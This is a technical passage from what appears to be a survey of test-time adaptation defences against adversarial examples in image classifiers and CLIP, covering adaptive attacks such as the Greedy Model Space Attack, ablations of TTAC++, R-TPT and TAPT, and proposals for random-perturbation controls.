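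APGD had one advantage, because Croce and colleagues ran it with several loss functions and counted the defence as beaten if any of the resulting images fooled it. The comparison still seems fair, since AutoAttack also takes the worst result from four attacks on the static model.

The same weakness affects Dent's "denying updates" result, an accuracy of 82.5%. With ordinary training, AutoAttack had fooled the static model on about 88% of images, so unperturbed images can explain little of Dent's accuracy, and Dent must have recovered about 71 of every 100 images. One of AutoAttack's four attacks looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so its images lie almost exactly on the decision boundary. When AutoAttack ran on Dent itself, accuracy was only 21.2%.

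### Greedy Model Space Attack

An attacker who wants to anticipate the update faces a circular problem, because the best perturbation depends on the adapted weights, which depend on the perturbation. Chen and colleagues first tried the Fixed Point Attack. It attacks the trained model, runs the defence on the attacked images to get new weights, attacks the model with those weights, and repeats. Finally, it keeps the set of images that did the most damage to the model adapted to them.

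The attack can go round in circles. Suppose there are only two possible settings of the weights, A and B, and three perturbations.

| Perturbation | Loss with weights A | Loss with weights B | Weights after adapting to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | B |
| b | 0 | 1 | A |
| c | 0.8 | 0.8 | A |

Starting from A, the attacker picks a, and the defence moves to B, where the loss is zero. The attacker then picks b, and the defence moves back to A. The attack never finds c, although c works whichever weights the defence uses.

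Greedy Model Space Attack avoids this by keeping every model it has seen:

1. Attack the trained model $F_0$.
2. Run the defence on the attacked images, which gives an adapted model $F_1$.
3. Find new perturbations that work against $F_0$ and $F_1$ together, by raising either their average loss or the lower of the two.
4. Adapt to the new images, add the resulting model to the collection, and repeat.
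5. Submit the set of images with the highest loss on the model adapted to it.

In the example, the attacker has both A and B by the second round. Perturbations a and b each have an average loss of 0.5 and c has 0.8, so the attacker picks c. The attack relies on perturbations transferring between similar models. If a perturbation fools every nearby version of the adapted network, it will probably also fool the version that results from adapting to it. The attacker doesn't need a gradient through the update, because they only have to run the update and look at the result.

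### Dent under stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues tested Dent+ on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with seven adversarially trained networks. They also designed a stronger transfer attack against it. For each image, they ran PGD 14 times on the static model, with different starting points and target classes, and kept the version with the most confident wrong prediction. The table gives robust accuracy for the three networks already mentioned.

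| Network | Static, AutoAttack | Dent+, AutoAttack on Dent+ itself | Dent+, AutoAttack from the static model | Dent+, confident PGD from the static model | Dent+, Greedy Model Space Attack (stronger version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| Wong | 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% | 44.3% |
| Ding | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.9% | 39.1% |

Chen and colleagues reproduced the original claim when they aimed AutoAttack at Dent+ itself, with gains over the static model of 21 to 27 points across the seven networks. The gain was 4 to 8 points when they transferred AutoAttack from the static model, and 0.2 to 2.4 points under Confident PGD. Even this last gain may come from an uneven comparison, because the static model had to withstand four attacks while Dent+ faced only one version of each image.

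An attack on the full defence should do at least as well as one that ignores the defence, since the attacker can always use the simpler method instead. Here it did 14 to 21 points worse. AutoAttack therefore seems to have malfunctioned on Dent+, which suggests obfuscated gradients.

Wang and colleagues had argued against this, partly because the update causes no numerical instability, but a related defence gives a reason for doubt. It adjusts the image to raise the classifier's confidence in whatever class it already predicts, which cannot change the prediction. Its designers still reported 79.2% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues explain that very high confidence flattens the loss, so both gradient attacks and attacks that use the output scores run into numerical problems. With RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, they measured 66.6% robust accuracy both with and without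 the defence. Dent also raises confidence, so it could cause the same problem, and running RayS on it would be a good check.

Greedy Model Space Attack beat confident PGD only on Ding's network, by 0.8 points. Anticipating the update was hardly necessary, because the fixed images from confident PGD had already removed nearly all of the accuracy gain from adaptation. Better generalisation and random perturbation should each have raised accuracy under this transfer attack, but Dent+ gained almost nothing, even though it changed the weights and followed a directed loss.

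It is still unclear which of the two explanations accounts for the 4 to 8 point gain in accuracy under transferred AutoAttack. The gain could come from correcting predictions on images close to the decision boundary, which either the batch term or random displacement might do.

In these tests, Dent+ changed clean accuracy by only −1.0 to +0.4 points compared with the static networks. An evaluator who relied on the argument from clean accuracy would have attributed Dent's 20-point gain to better generalisation, although most of the gain arose because the attack failed.

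### Runtime masking and cleansing

Another defence, runtime masking and cleansing, changes the weights in a much more targeted way. It stores training images and attacked versions of them (on CIFAR-10, the 50,000 training images and four attacked versions of each). For each test image, it finds the 1,024 stored images with the most similar features and fine-tunes the network on them using their known labels. It then classifies the test image and keeps the new weights for the next one.

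Chen and colleagues ran it on sequences of 1,000 images, starting from an ordinary network and from an adversarially trained one.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Static, clean images | 94.3% | 83.2% |
| Defended, clean images | 93.1% | 90.9% |
| Static, AutoAttack | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| Defended, AutoAttack from the static model | 94.2% | 77.9% |
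| Defended, PGD from the static model | 97.6% | 71.7% |
| Defended, Fixed Point Attack | 8.5% | 40.8% |
| Defended, Greedy Model Space Attack (stronger version) | 8.0% | 39.6% |

The ordinary network's accuracy on transferred images rose from 0% to over 94%. Small random changes to the weights are unlikely to do this, since Liu and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended network remained mostly effective against random weights. The defended network was more accurate on images attacked with PGD than on clean ones. Perhaps the perturbation made the true class easier to look up, because the store contains similarly attacked training images.

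Against an attacker who simulates the updates, the ordinary network's accuracy falls to 8%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy is almost five points lower than it is without adaptation, although adaptation raised its clean accuracy by 7.7 points. So adaptation can improve a network's accuracy on clean images and on a fixed set of attacked images while making it less robust in the worst case.

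An attacker who knows the current weights can still fail to beat a defence that keeps the weights from earlier updates. In the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, an extended version of this defence was 81.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew those weights but didn't anticipate the next update. Greedy Model Space Attack reduced the accuracy to 23.5%.

The same paper includes a defence that kept its gain under adaptive attacks. It combines adversarial training with a term that makes the network represent the test images like the attacked training images. It scored at least 53.5% under every attack tested, compared with 41.1% for adversarial training alone, and lost about one point of clean accuracy. This looks like the benefit from a batch that the theorem allows. But the defender also used randomness that the attacker didn't know, and in the 2022 paper retraining with fresh randomness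 alone gained almost nine points. The networks and baselines differ, so we can't work out how much the test images contributed by subtracting one gain from the other.

### The case study of nine defences

Croce and colleagues evaluated nine defences that run an optimisation or other iterative procedure at test time. They did not evaluate Dent, runtime masking and cleansing, or Huang's meta-trained method. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255.

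| Defence | What it changes | Reported | Re-evaluated | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | Activations, through an ODE layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | Activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Raising the loss for all classes at once | Image | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raising confidence in the predicted class | Image | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purification | Image | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
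| One learned gradient step | Image | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Discriminator between clean and attacked images | Image | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive loss (Mao and colleagues) | Image | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Denoising with a generative model | Image | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Of the five defences built on a robust static model, four made it worse, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and the fifth did not improve it. The other defences started from models with little or no robustness and kept some of their gain. The clearest case is the generative denoiser, but its accuracy of 33.7% is still well below what adversarial training achieves.

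Seven of the nine defences change the image without changing the classifier's weights. The other two adjust activations or run them through an ODE layer. The results therefore apply to weight updates only by analogy, though some of the evaluation mistakes would be easy to repeat with any defence.

Closed-loop control is the method most similar to a weight update. It adds an offset to the activations at each layer and optimises the offsets for every input. Croce and colleagues attacked it by computing the offsets, treating them as constants, and taking the gradient through the final pass alone. In their reproduction this reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD lowered it further to 5.6%. The designers had reported 50%. They had argued that adaptive attacks were infeasible because the attacker would have to drive the offsets to zero and differentiate through the optimisation, but neither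 step was necessary. The same shortcut works for weight updates, where it means dropping the second term of the chain rule.

### What a vanished gain refutes

One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of worst-case robustness, and the attacks by Chen and colleagues refute the claims for Dent+ and for runtime masking and cleansing.

A defence's failure against an adaptive attack doesn't show why it raised accuracy on the original attacked images, because the adaptive attack produces new images. The store of labelled neighbours in runtime masking and cleansing probably helped the network classify the PGD images, even though an attacker could later exploit it. Separating the effect of generalisation from that of perturbation on the original images requires a control such as matched random perturbation.

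Dent+ under confident PGD is different because its gain shrank to only one or two points on a fixed set of images from the static model. Replacing the update with noise on those images could therefore reveal little.

### Later work

Attackers can also make an adapted model misclassify unperturbed images by adding a small share of malicious images to the same test batch (*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*). A static model is not vulnerable to this attack because it classifies each image separately.

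Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that researchers may have overstated this kind of risk by giving the attacker too much power. They still find attacks that work under their own assumptions. Images designed to produce high-entropy predictions disrupt methods that minimise entropy, but a defender can counter this by ignoring uncertain predictions. Su and colleagues therefore also craft images that the model misclassifies with low entropy. Confident mistakes also removed most of Dent's gain, but these experiments use them to corrupt later updates.

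Papers have continued to report large gains under AutoAttack. *TAPT* (2024), which adapts prompts for CLIP at test time, reports improvements of 36.6% and 38.0% on two versions of the model. After Dent, such figures need support from confident transfer attacks and attacks that simulate the update.

Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) ask instead whether adversarial training during adaptation can make a non-robust pretrained model robust, using only a small set of unlabelled images from the target domain. The adapted model is meant to resist new attacks made after the update, so evaluators could freeze its weights and attack it directly. Any gain over the original model under that attack could not come from the attacker using outdated weights.

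## Ablation studies that remove the adaptation or replace it with noise

An ablation study removes one part of a method and measures how much performance drops. If a defence keeps most of its gain with the parameter update switched off, neither better weights nor randomly perturbed weights can be the main cause. The result also depends on what replaces the removed part and whether the evaluators recompute the attack.

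### TTAC++ on a frozen set of attacked images

In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared several adaptation methods on one fixed set of attacked CIFAR-10 test images. They generated the images by attacking an ordinary ResNet-50 with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, so this is a transfer attack from the static model.

The TTAC++ method has two main parts. Anchored clustering groups the test images by predicted class and adjusts the network until the features of each group have roughly the same mean and covariance as that class's features had in training. Self-training makes two altered copies of each image, one changed slightly by flipping and cropping and the other changed much more. If the network is at least 90% confident about the first copy, it learns to give the second copy the same label.

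An earlier method, TTAC, uses the clustering without the self-training, and Su and colleagues also tested self-training alone. Together these results serve as an ablation. The table gives error rates on adversarial examples and, for comparison, on natural corruptions.

| Method | Error, natural corruptions | Error, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.2% | 93.1% |
| Re-estimated normalisation averages | 15.5% | 81.2% |
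| TENT | 14.3% | 85.1% |
| SHOT | 14.0% | 79.7% |
| Self-training alone | 14.7% | 40.3% |
| TTAC++ without training statistics | 11.6% | 34.6% |
| TTAC (clustering, no self-training) | 10.9% | 46.8% |
| TTAC++ with training statistics | 9.8% | 26.3% |

Removing self-training from the full method raised the error on attacked images from 26.3% to 46.8%. In the version without training statistics, which infers the class averages from the classifier's weights, removing clustering raised the error from 34.6% to 40.3%.

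Self-training is no better than TENT or SHOT on natural corruptions, but its error on attacked images is about half of theirs. A general improvement in the weights would not obviously produce this pattern. Su and colleagues attribute the difference to data augmentation, the random flips, crops and other changes that self-training makes to each image. They think these changes smooth out the adversarial noise, so the network predicts better labels for the altered copies and then learns from those labels.

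Two other results fit this view. SHOT also trains on the network's own predicted labels, but Su and colleagues count it among the methods without this kind of self-training, and its error stayed near 80%. TTT++ had an error of 69.0% without its contrastive branch and 32.7% with it. Contrastive learning also uses altered copies of each image. The TTT++ comparison is harder to interpret because the branch changes the original training as well as the adaptation.

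TENT is a useful test of the perturbation explanation because its entropy steps move the weights further than re-estimating the normalisation averages alone. These steps reduced the error on natural corruptions by about a point but raised it on attacked images by four points. Entropy steps tend to reinforce existing predictions, and most of those on the attacked images were wrong.

The gain from TTAC++ also cannot depend much on fitting the weights to the image being classified. Su and colleagues describe a procedure that classifies each image as it arrives and updates the network only after every 256 images, so each prediction comes from weights adapted to earlier images. Since all the perturbations came from the same static network, they may share patterns that the adapted network learns to ignore. When the method made several passes through the whole test set, its error fell further, to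 12.6%.

These updates are much larger than the ten small steps of Sun and colleagues. TTAC++ keeps a queue of up to 4,096 recent images and goes through it four times after each new batch, for a total of about 2,000 gradient steps over the test set. Random noise of the same total size might ruin the network, but Su and colleagues did not include a random-weight control. They tested the components of TTAC++ one by one, but only on natural corruptions.

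### Augmentation without an update

*R-TPT* includes an ablation that tests the augmentation explanation directly by having CLIP classify the altered copies without updating any parameters.

CLIP turns an image and a set of short texts, such as "a photo of a cat", into lists of numbers called embeddings, and chooses the class whose text is most similar to the image. R-TPT changes only the numbers that represent the words around the class name. It starts with the values for the four words "a photo of a" and takes one gradient step on them for each test image, leaving the image encoder unchanged.

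The method first makes 64 views of the image by random augmentation and keeps the ones with the most confident predictions. An earlier method, TPT, lowers the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ over these views. With $B$ views and predictions $p^b$, that entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[H(p^b)+\mathrm{KL}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big].$$

R-TPT lowers only the uncertainty of each view's own prediction. It does not lower the distance between each view's prediction and the average, because the original view of an attacked image can be confidently wrong and distort that average. Reducing the distance would then pull the other views towards the mistake.

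R-TPT makes its final prediction by averaging over the views, giving more weight to views whose embeddings are similar to their nearest neighbours. An attacked image tends to be an outlier among its own augmented copies, so its weight is close to zero.

The ablation used a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The PGD attack targeted the model before adaptation, with a perturbation budget of 1.0, presumably out of 255. It did not account for the defence.

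| Prompt update | Final prediction from | Clean, eight datasets | Robust, eight datasets | Clean, ImageNet and variants | Robust, ImageNet and variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Original image | 53.2% | 2.4% | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| Yes | Original image | 55.2% | 3.6% | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| No | Plain average of views | 50.6% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 29.5% |
| Yes | Plain average of views | 53.3% | 44.3% | 46.7% | 34.2% |
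| No | Weighted average of views | 51.6% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Weighted average of views | 53.7% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 35.4% |

On the eight datasets, the full R-TPT method gained 43.4 points of robust accuracy, while averaging predictions over altered copies of each image, without changing any parameter, gained 38.9. Once the average was weighted, updating the prompt added only 1.5 points. Most of R-TPT's robustness therefore comes from predicting on altered images rather than from better generalisation or random perturbation through a parameter update. An attack computed for the exact original pixels fools the model less reliably when those pixels are altered.

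The aircraft dataset distorts these averages slightly. The attack probably did not work there, since each method's accuracy was the same with and without it (15.7% for undefended CLIP). Excluding that dataset, robust accuracy is 0.5% for CLIP, 44.8% for the plain average and 49.9% for the full method, so augmentation still accounts for about 90% of the gain.

On its own, the update raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points on the eight datasets and 3.0 points on ImageNet and its variants. A random change to the prompt is unlikely to cause such a rise, so the update probably improves generalisation. But the update alone recovered only about one attacked image in a hundred.

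Undirected changes to the prompt do not seem to help much either. In another test, *R-TPT* computed attacks using templates such as "a origami" and "a toy", while CLIP presumably kept its usual prompt. CLIP remained vulnerable to all of these attacks. The test resembles a control in which the prompt changes after the attack for reasons unrelated to the image, though it covered only one texture dataset.

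### When the prompt update matters more

Unlike PGD, the CW and DeepFool attacks look for a small perturbation that is just enough to change the label. The table compares TPT with CLIP under all three attacks.

| Attack | CLIP, flowers | TPT, flowers | CLIP, textures | TPT, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| CW | 0.8% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 21.3% |
| DeepFool | 0.4% | 10.8% | 7.6% | 24.4% |

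TPT recovers many more images when the attack leaves them near the decision boundary. Small random changes would also do best on such images, so we cannot tell from these results whether the direction of the update mattered. The results do show that a reported gain from prompt tuning can depend heavily on the choice of attack.

The update also contributed more on an adversarially trained version of CLIP. At a budget of 4.0, robust accuracy was 13.1% without a defence, 17.1% with TPT, 19.8% with a plain average of views and 21.7% with R-TPT. It is harder to push an input far past the decision boundary of an adversarially trained network, which may explain why a small change to the prompt has more effect. TPT's four-point gain would be a good test case for random prompts, because it does not depend on augmenting the final prediction.

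### TAPT removes the update but does not replace it

*TAPT* tunes prompts in the image encoder as well as the text encoder, so its update can change the image's features. The prompts start from values found by adversarial training on ImageNet. For each test image, TAPT makes 64 views, keeps the most confident tenth, and takes one gradient step on

$$L=L_{\text{entropy}}+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}},\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

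$L_{\text{entropy}}$ is the entropy of the average prediction over the selected views. The other two terms compare the mean and variance of the views' embeddings with values recorded on ImageNet, with adversarially trained prompts for $L_{\text{adv}}$ and ordinary prompts for $L_{\text{clean}}$. TAPT resets the prompts before the next image.

The ablation varied the number of update steps. With zero steps, the model keeps its adversarially trained prompts, so this setting shows the effect of removing the update. Under PGD, the first step improved accuracy substantially, and further steps usually added less. For the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP with separate image and text prompts, the update raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.2% to about 54%.

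That increase may have occurred partly because AutoAttack images transfer poorly to the updated model. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the model scored 65.3% under PGD and 57.1% under AutoAttack without the update, and 79.0% and 80.3% with it. AutoAttack was therefore the stronger attack only before the update, as with the neural ODE defence. In the threat model in *TAPT*, the attacker perturbs images before inference, which suggests that the attack did not account for the update. With the other version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, AutoAttack remained stronger than PGD after the update, but its advantage shrank from 17.6 points to 1.5.

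Clean accuracy also rose, by an average of 9.6, 0.8 and 10.4 points for the three prompt designs. Much of this gain seems to be a recovery of accuracy lost with the adversarially trained prompts. On satellite images, for example, TAPT with separate prompts raised clean accuracy from 17.2% to 48.3%, but the same architecture with an ordinary prompt scored 42.2% in the *R-TPT* experiments. Some recovery is expected because $L_{\text{clean}}$ pulls the embeddings towards those from ordinary prompts, and it gives no direct evidence about what happens on attacked images.

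The most informative ablation varied how often TAPT resets its prompts.

| Reset after | Robust accuracy, ImageNet | Robust accuracy, ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Every image | 49.9% | 47.9% |
| 8 images | 51.1% | 47.5% |
| 32 images | 51.6% | 44.5% |
| Never | 0.5% | 3.8% |

Keeping the updates for a while helped on ImageNet, where the starting prompts and the recorded values came from, but soon hurt on the other datasets. Without any resets, the model almost stopped working, much as TENT did after repeated passes. An attack computed for the original prompts should have become less well matched to the model as the prompts moved away, so displacement alone cannot sustain the gain. This rules out only the idea that *more* displacement is always better. A single random step of the same size might still have produced some of the original improvement.

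### Random noise instead of a counterattack

The clearest comparison between a directed change and a random one comes from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, which changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Its method, Test-time Counterattacks, looks for a perturbation that moves the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le4/255}\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|.$$

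Here $f$ is CLIP's image encoder. The objective contains no class labels or predictions. It rewards moving away from the current embedding, but not towards any particular class.

The method starts with random noise of up to 4/255 per colour value and measures how much the embedding moves, relative to its length:

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, the method stops and classifies the image with only the random noise added. Otherwise it takes two gradient steps and combines the perturbations from all stages in a weighted sum. With the default settings, the weights are 1.6% for the initial noise, 11.7% for the first step and 86.7% for the second.

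Adding random noise without taking gradient steps is the zero-step version of the defence. The table gives averages over 16 datasets and includes a second baseline, which averages predictions over flipped and cropped views. All attacks used PGD on the original CLIP model and did not account for the defence.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 1/255 | Robust accuracy, budget 4/255 |
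|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Random noise | 61.6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Average over nine views | 61.8% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
| Counterattack, two steps | 59.8% | 39.2% | not reported |
| Counterattack, five steps | 56.0% | not reported | 20.6% |

The noise barely changed average clean accuracy, but its effect varied by dataset. Accuracy on satellite images rose by 10.7 points, from 42.6% to 53.2%, for reasons that are unclear. Across the other 15 datasets, it fell by about 0.6 points on average, with the largest loss, 3.9 points, on CIFAR-10. That average loss is small for noise four times as large as the weaker attack's budget.

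Random noise added to the inputs raised robust accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 36.5 for the counterattack, so the direction of the change clearly mattered. Judging by the small loss of clean accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that random noise could be responsible for the gain.

The two changes differed in size. Uniform noise between −4/255 and 4/255 has a root mean square of about 2.3/255, whereas repeated gradient steps can push many pixels close to the limit of 4/255. A fairer control would randomly raise or lower every pixel by 4/255, though this is unlikely to close the 35-point gap.

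A larger problem with treating this as evidence for better generalisation is that the counterattack needs to be directed because small random noise hardly moves the embedding of an attacked image. In samples of 100 images per dataset, small noise moved the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones, which *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* calls "false stability". Only larger noise moved the attacked images' embeddings a lot. The counterattack may therefore work because it moves the output far enough, whether or not the change suits the correct class. This would be a version of the perturbation explanation in which small random noise fails because it barely changes the output.

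The paper's theoretical reason for false stability is less convincing than the measurements. It argues that an attack leaves the image where the encoder is very sensitive in one direction, and that random noise rarely points that way. But for small independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|^2\approx\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2,$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared sensitivities of all outputs to all pixels. Greater sensitivity in one direction would increase this sum if the others stayed the same. A smaller movement means that attacked images lie where the encoder is less sensitive overall.

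To separate the two explanations, one could increase the random noise until it moves the embedding as far as the counterattack does, then compare robust accuracy. If accuracy were still much higher with the counterattack, its benefit would depend on its direction as well as on how far it moves the embedding. But noise that strong might also destroy the image's content.

Averaging over flipped and cropped views involves no optimisation, yet it recovered almost as many images as the counterattack at the smaller budget, and clean accuracy did not fall. It was less reliable, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points across three runs. An attacker could also prepare for it, for instance with expectation over transformation (EoT).

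The same is true of the counterattack. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* describes an adaptive attack that approximates the defence with a single gradient step and differentiates through it, but reports no accuracy under that attack. The 39.2% was therefore measured against an attacker who does not know about the defence.

### A defence that stays inactive on clean images

The threshold on $\tau$ helps show how a defence preserves clean accuracy. Raising the threshold makes the method counterattack more images, including clean ones.

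| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.10 | 61.5% | 18.1% |
| 0.20 | 59.8% | 39.2% |
| 0.30 | 54.2% | 43.9% |
| 0.40 | 47.8% | 44.5% |

With a threshold of 0.4, clean accuracy is 13.8 points below CLIP's, so the directed change that recovers attacked images does a lot of harm to clean ones. At the default threshold, the method avoids most of this damage by not applying the change. On CIFAR-10, for example, its clean accuracy is 81.18%, the same as with random noise alone, which suggests that it counterattacked almost none of the clean images.

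An evaluator who saw only the default result might conclude that the change suits both clean and attacked images. This defence is designed to change clean images very little and attacked images a lot, which the earlier worked example assumed was possible.

Counterattacks also help adversarially trained models much less. Robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 29.1% on one such version of CLIP and from 28.8% to 30.8% on another. A third version, whose adversarial training used no labels, gained more, from 20.0% to 33.9%. The first two have much less sensitive image encoders, so the same pixel budget probably moves their embeddings less. Most weight-update defences also start from adversarially trained networks, so the 36.5-point gain on ordinary CLIP is a poor guide to what to expect there.

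### Adaptation that is itself adversarial training

Random displacement is a much less natural explanation when the update trains the network on new attacks. Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026), in *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, use a copy of the ordinary pretrained network as a teacher. The teacher adapts to unlabelled images from the new environment, either before the student trains or alongside it, to improve its clean accuracy. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions even when an attack changes the image.

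With $g$ for the teacher's class probabilities and $f$ for the student's, the objective is

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big)+\beta\max_{\hat x}\mathrm{KL}\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat x$ ranges over the permitted perturbations of $x$. The first term keeps the student accurate on clean images as long as the teacher is right. The second lowers the worst disagreement an attack can cause, and $\beta$ sets its importance.

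Bianchettin and colleagues compare this with a version that keeps the first term but replaces $g(x)$ with $f(x)$ in the second. The student is then trained to match its own prediction on the clean input instead of the teacher's. Both versions use adversarial training.

A two-class example shows why the reference matters. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class 90% probability on every image, and the student has collapsed to giving each class 50%. The first term is about 0.37 in both versions. In the self-consistency version, the second term is zero because the student's prediction never changes, so increasing $\beta$ does not discourage the collapse. With the teacher as reference, the second term is also about 0.37 before multiplying by $\beta$. At $\beta=5$ the total loss is then about 2.2, compared with 0.37 for the self-consistency version.

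Their theoretical argument, based on the gradients, is that an update in the self-consistency version changes both the attacked prediction and the clean prediction that serves as its target, whereas only the attacked prediction changes if the teacher is fixed during the student's update. Bianchettin and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with altered colours and lighting. They report that using the teacher as the reference made optimisation more stable and gave a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

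There is no particular reason why a random change to an ordinary network would lower the maximum inside this objective. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, random weights without adversarial training gave no extra robustness. Attacking the final network with its weights frozen would rule out displacement, but evaluators would still have to check for obfuscated gradients.

The teacher also limits how much the student can learn, because if it mislabels a clean image, the second term trains the student to keep that wrong label under attack. To check how much the attacks contribute, one could repeat the training with random pixel noise of the same budget in place of $\hat x$. If the student trained on attacks were more robust to a strong attack than the one trained on noise, the difference would come from training on worst-case perturbations, not from the teacher's labels or from training on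 altered images in general.

### A random-prompt control

The main ablations of R-TPT and TAPT do not include random perturbations of the prompts that match the size of the adaptation updates. This matters little for R-TPT, because augmentation supplies most of the gain without any update. TAPT's gain, however, could come from the direction of the update or simply from moving the prompts, and comparing zero steps with one does not separate the two.

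The missing experiment would be easy to run. Both methods take a single step with a version of Adam, an optimiser whose first step moves each number by almost exactly the learning rate, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. For R-TPT, this step changes each number in the prompt by about 0.005, apart from a small correction for weight decay. Choosing the signs at random would change each number by the same amount as the real update, but without using any information from the image.

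Random changes to the prompt are also more likely to affect the outputs than random changes to a full network. In the versions of CLIP that R-TPT uses, the prompt has four words of 512 numbers each, or 2,048 adjustable values. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed gradient then has a standard deviation of about 0.022, compared with 0.001 for a million weights. If a random prompt failed to improve robust accuracy, that would therefore be stronger evidence against the perturbation explanation than if random noise failed to do so in a much larger set of weights.
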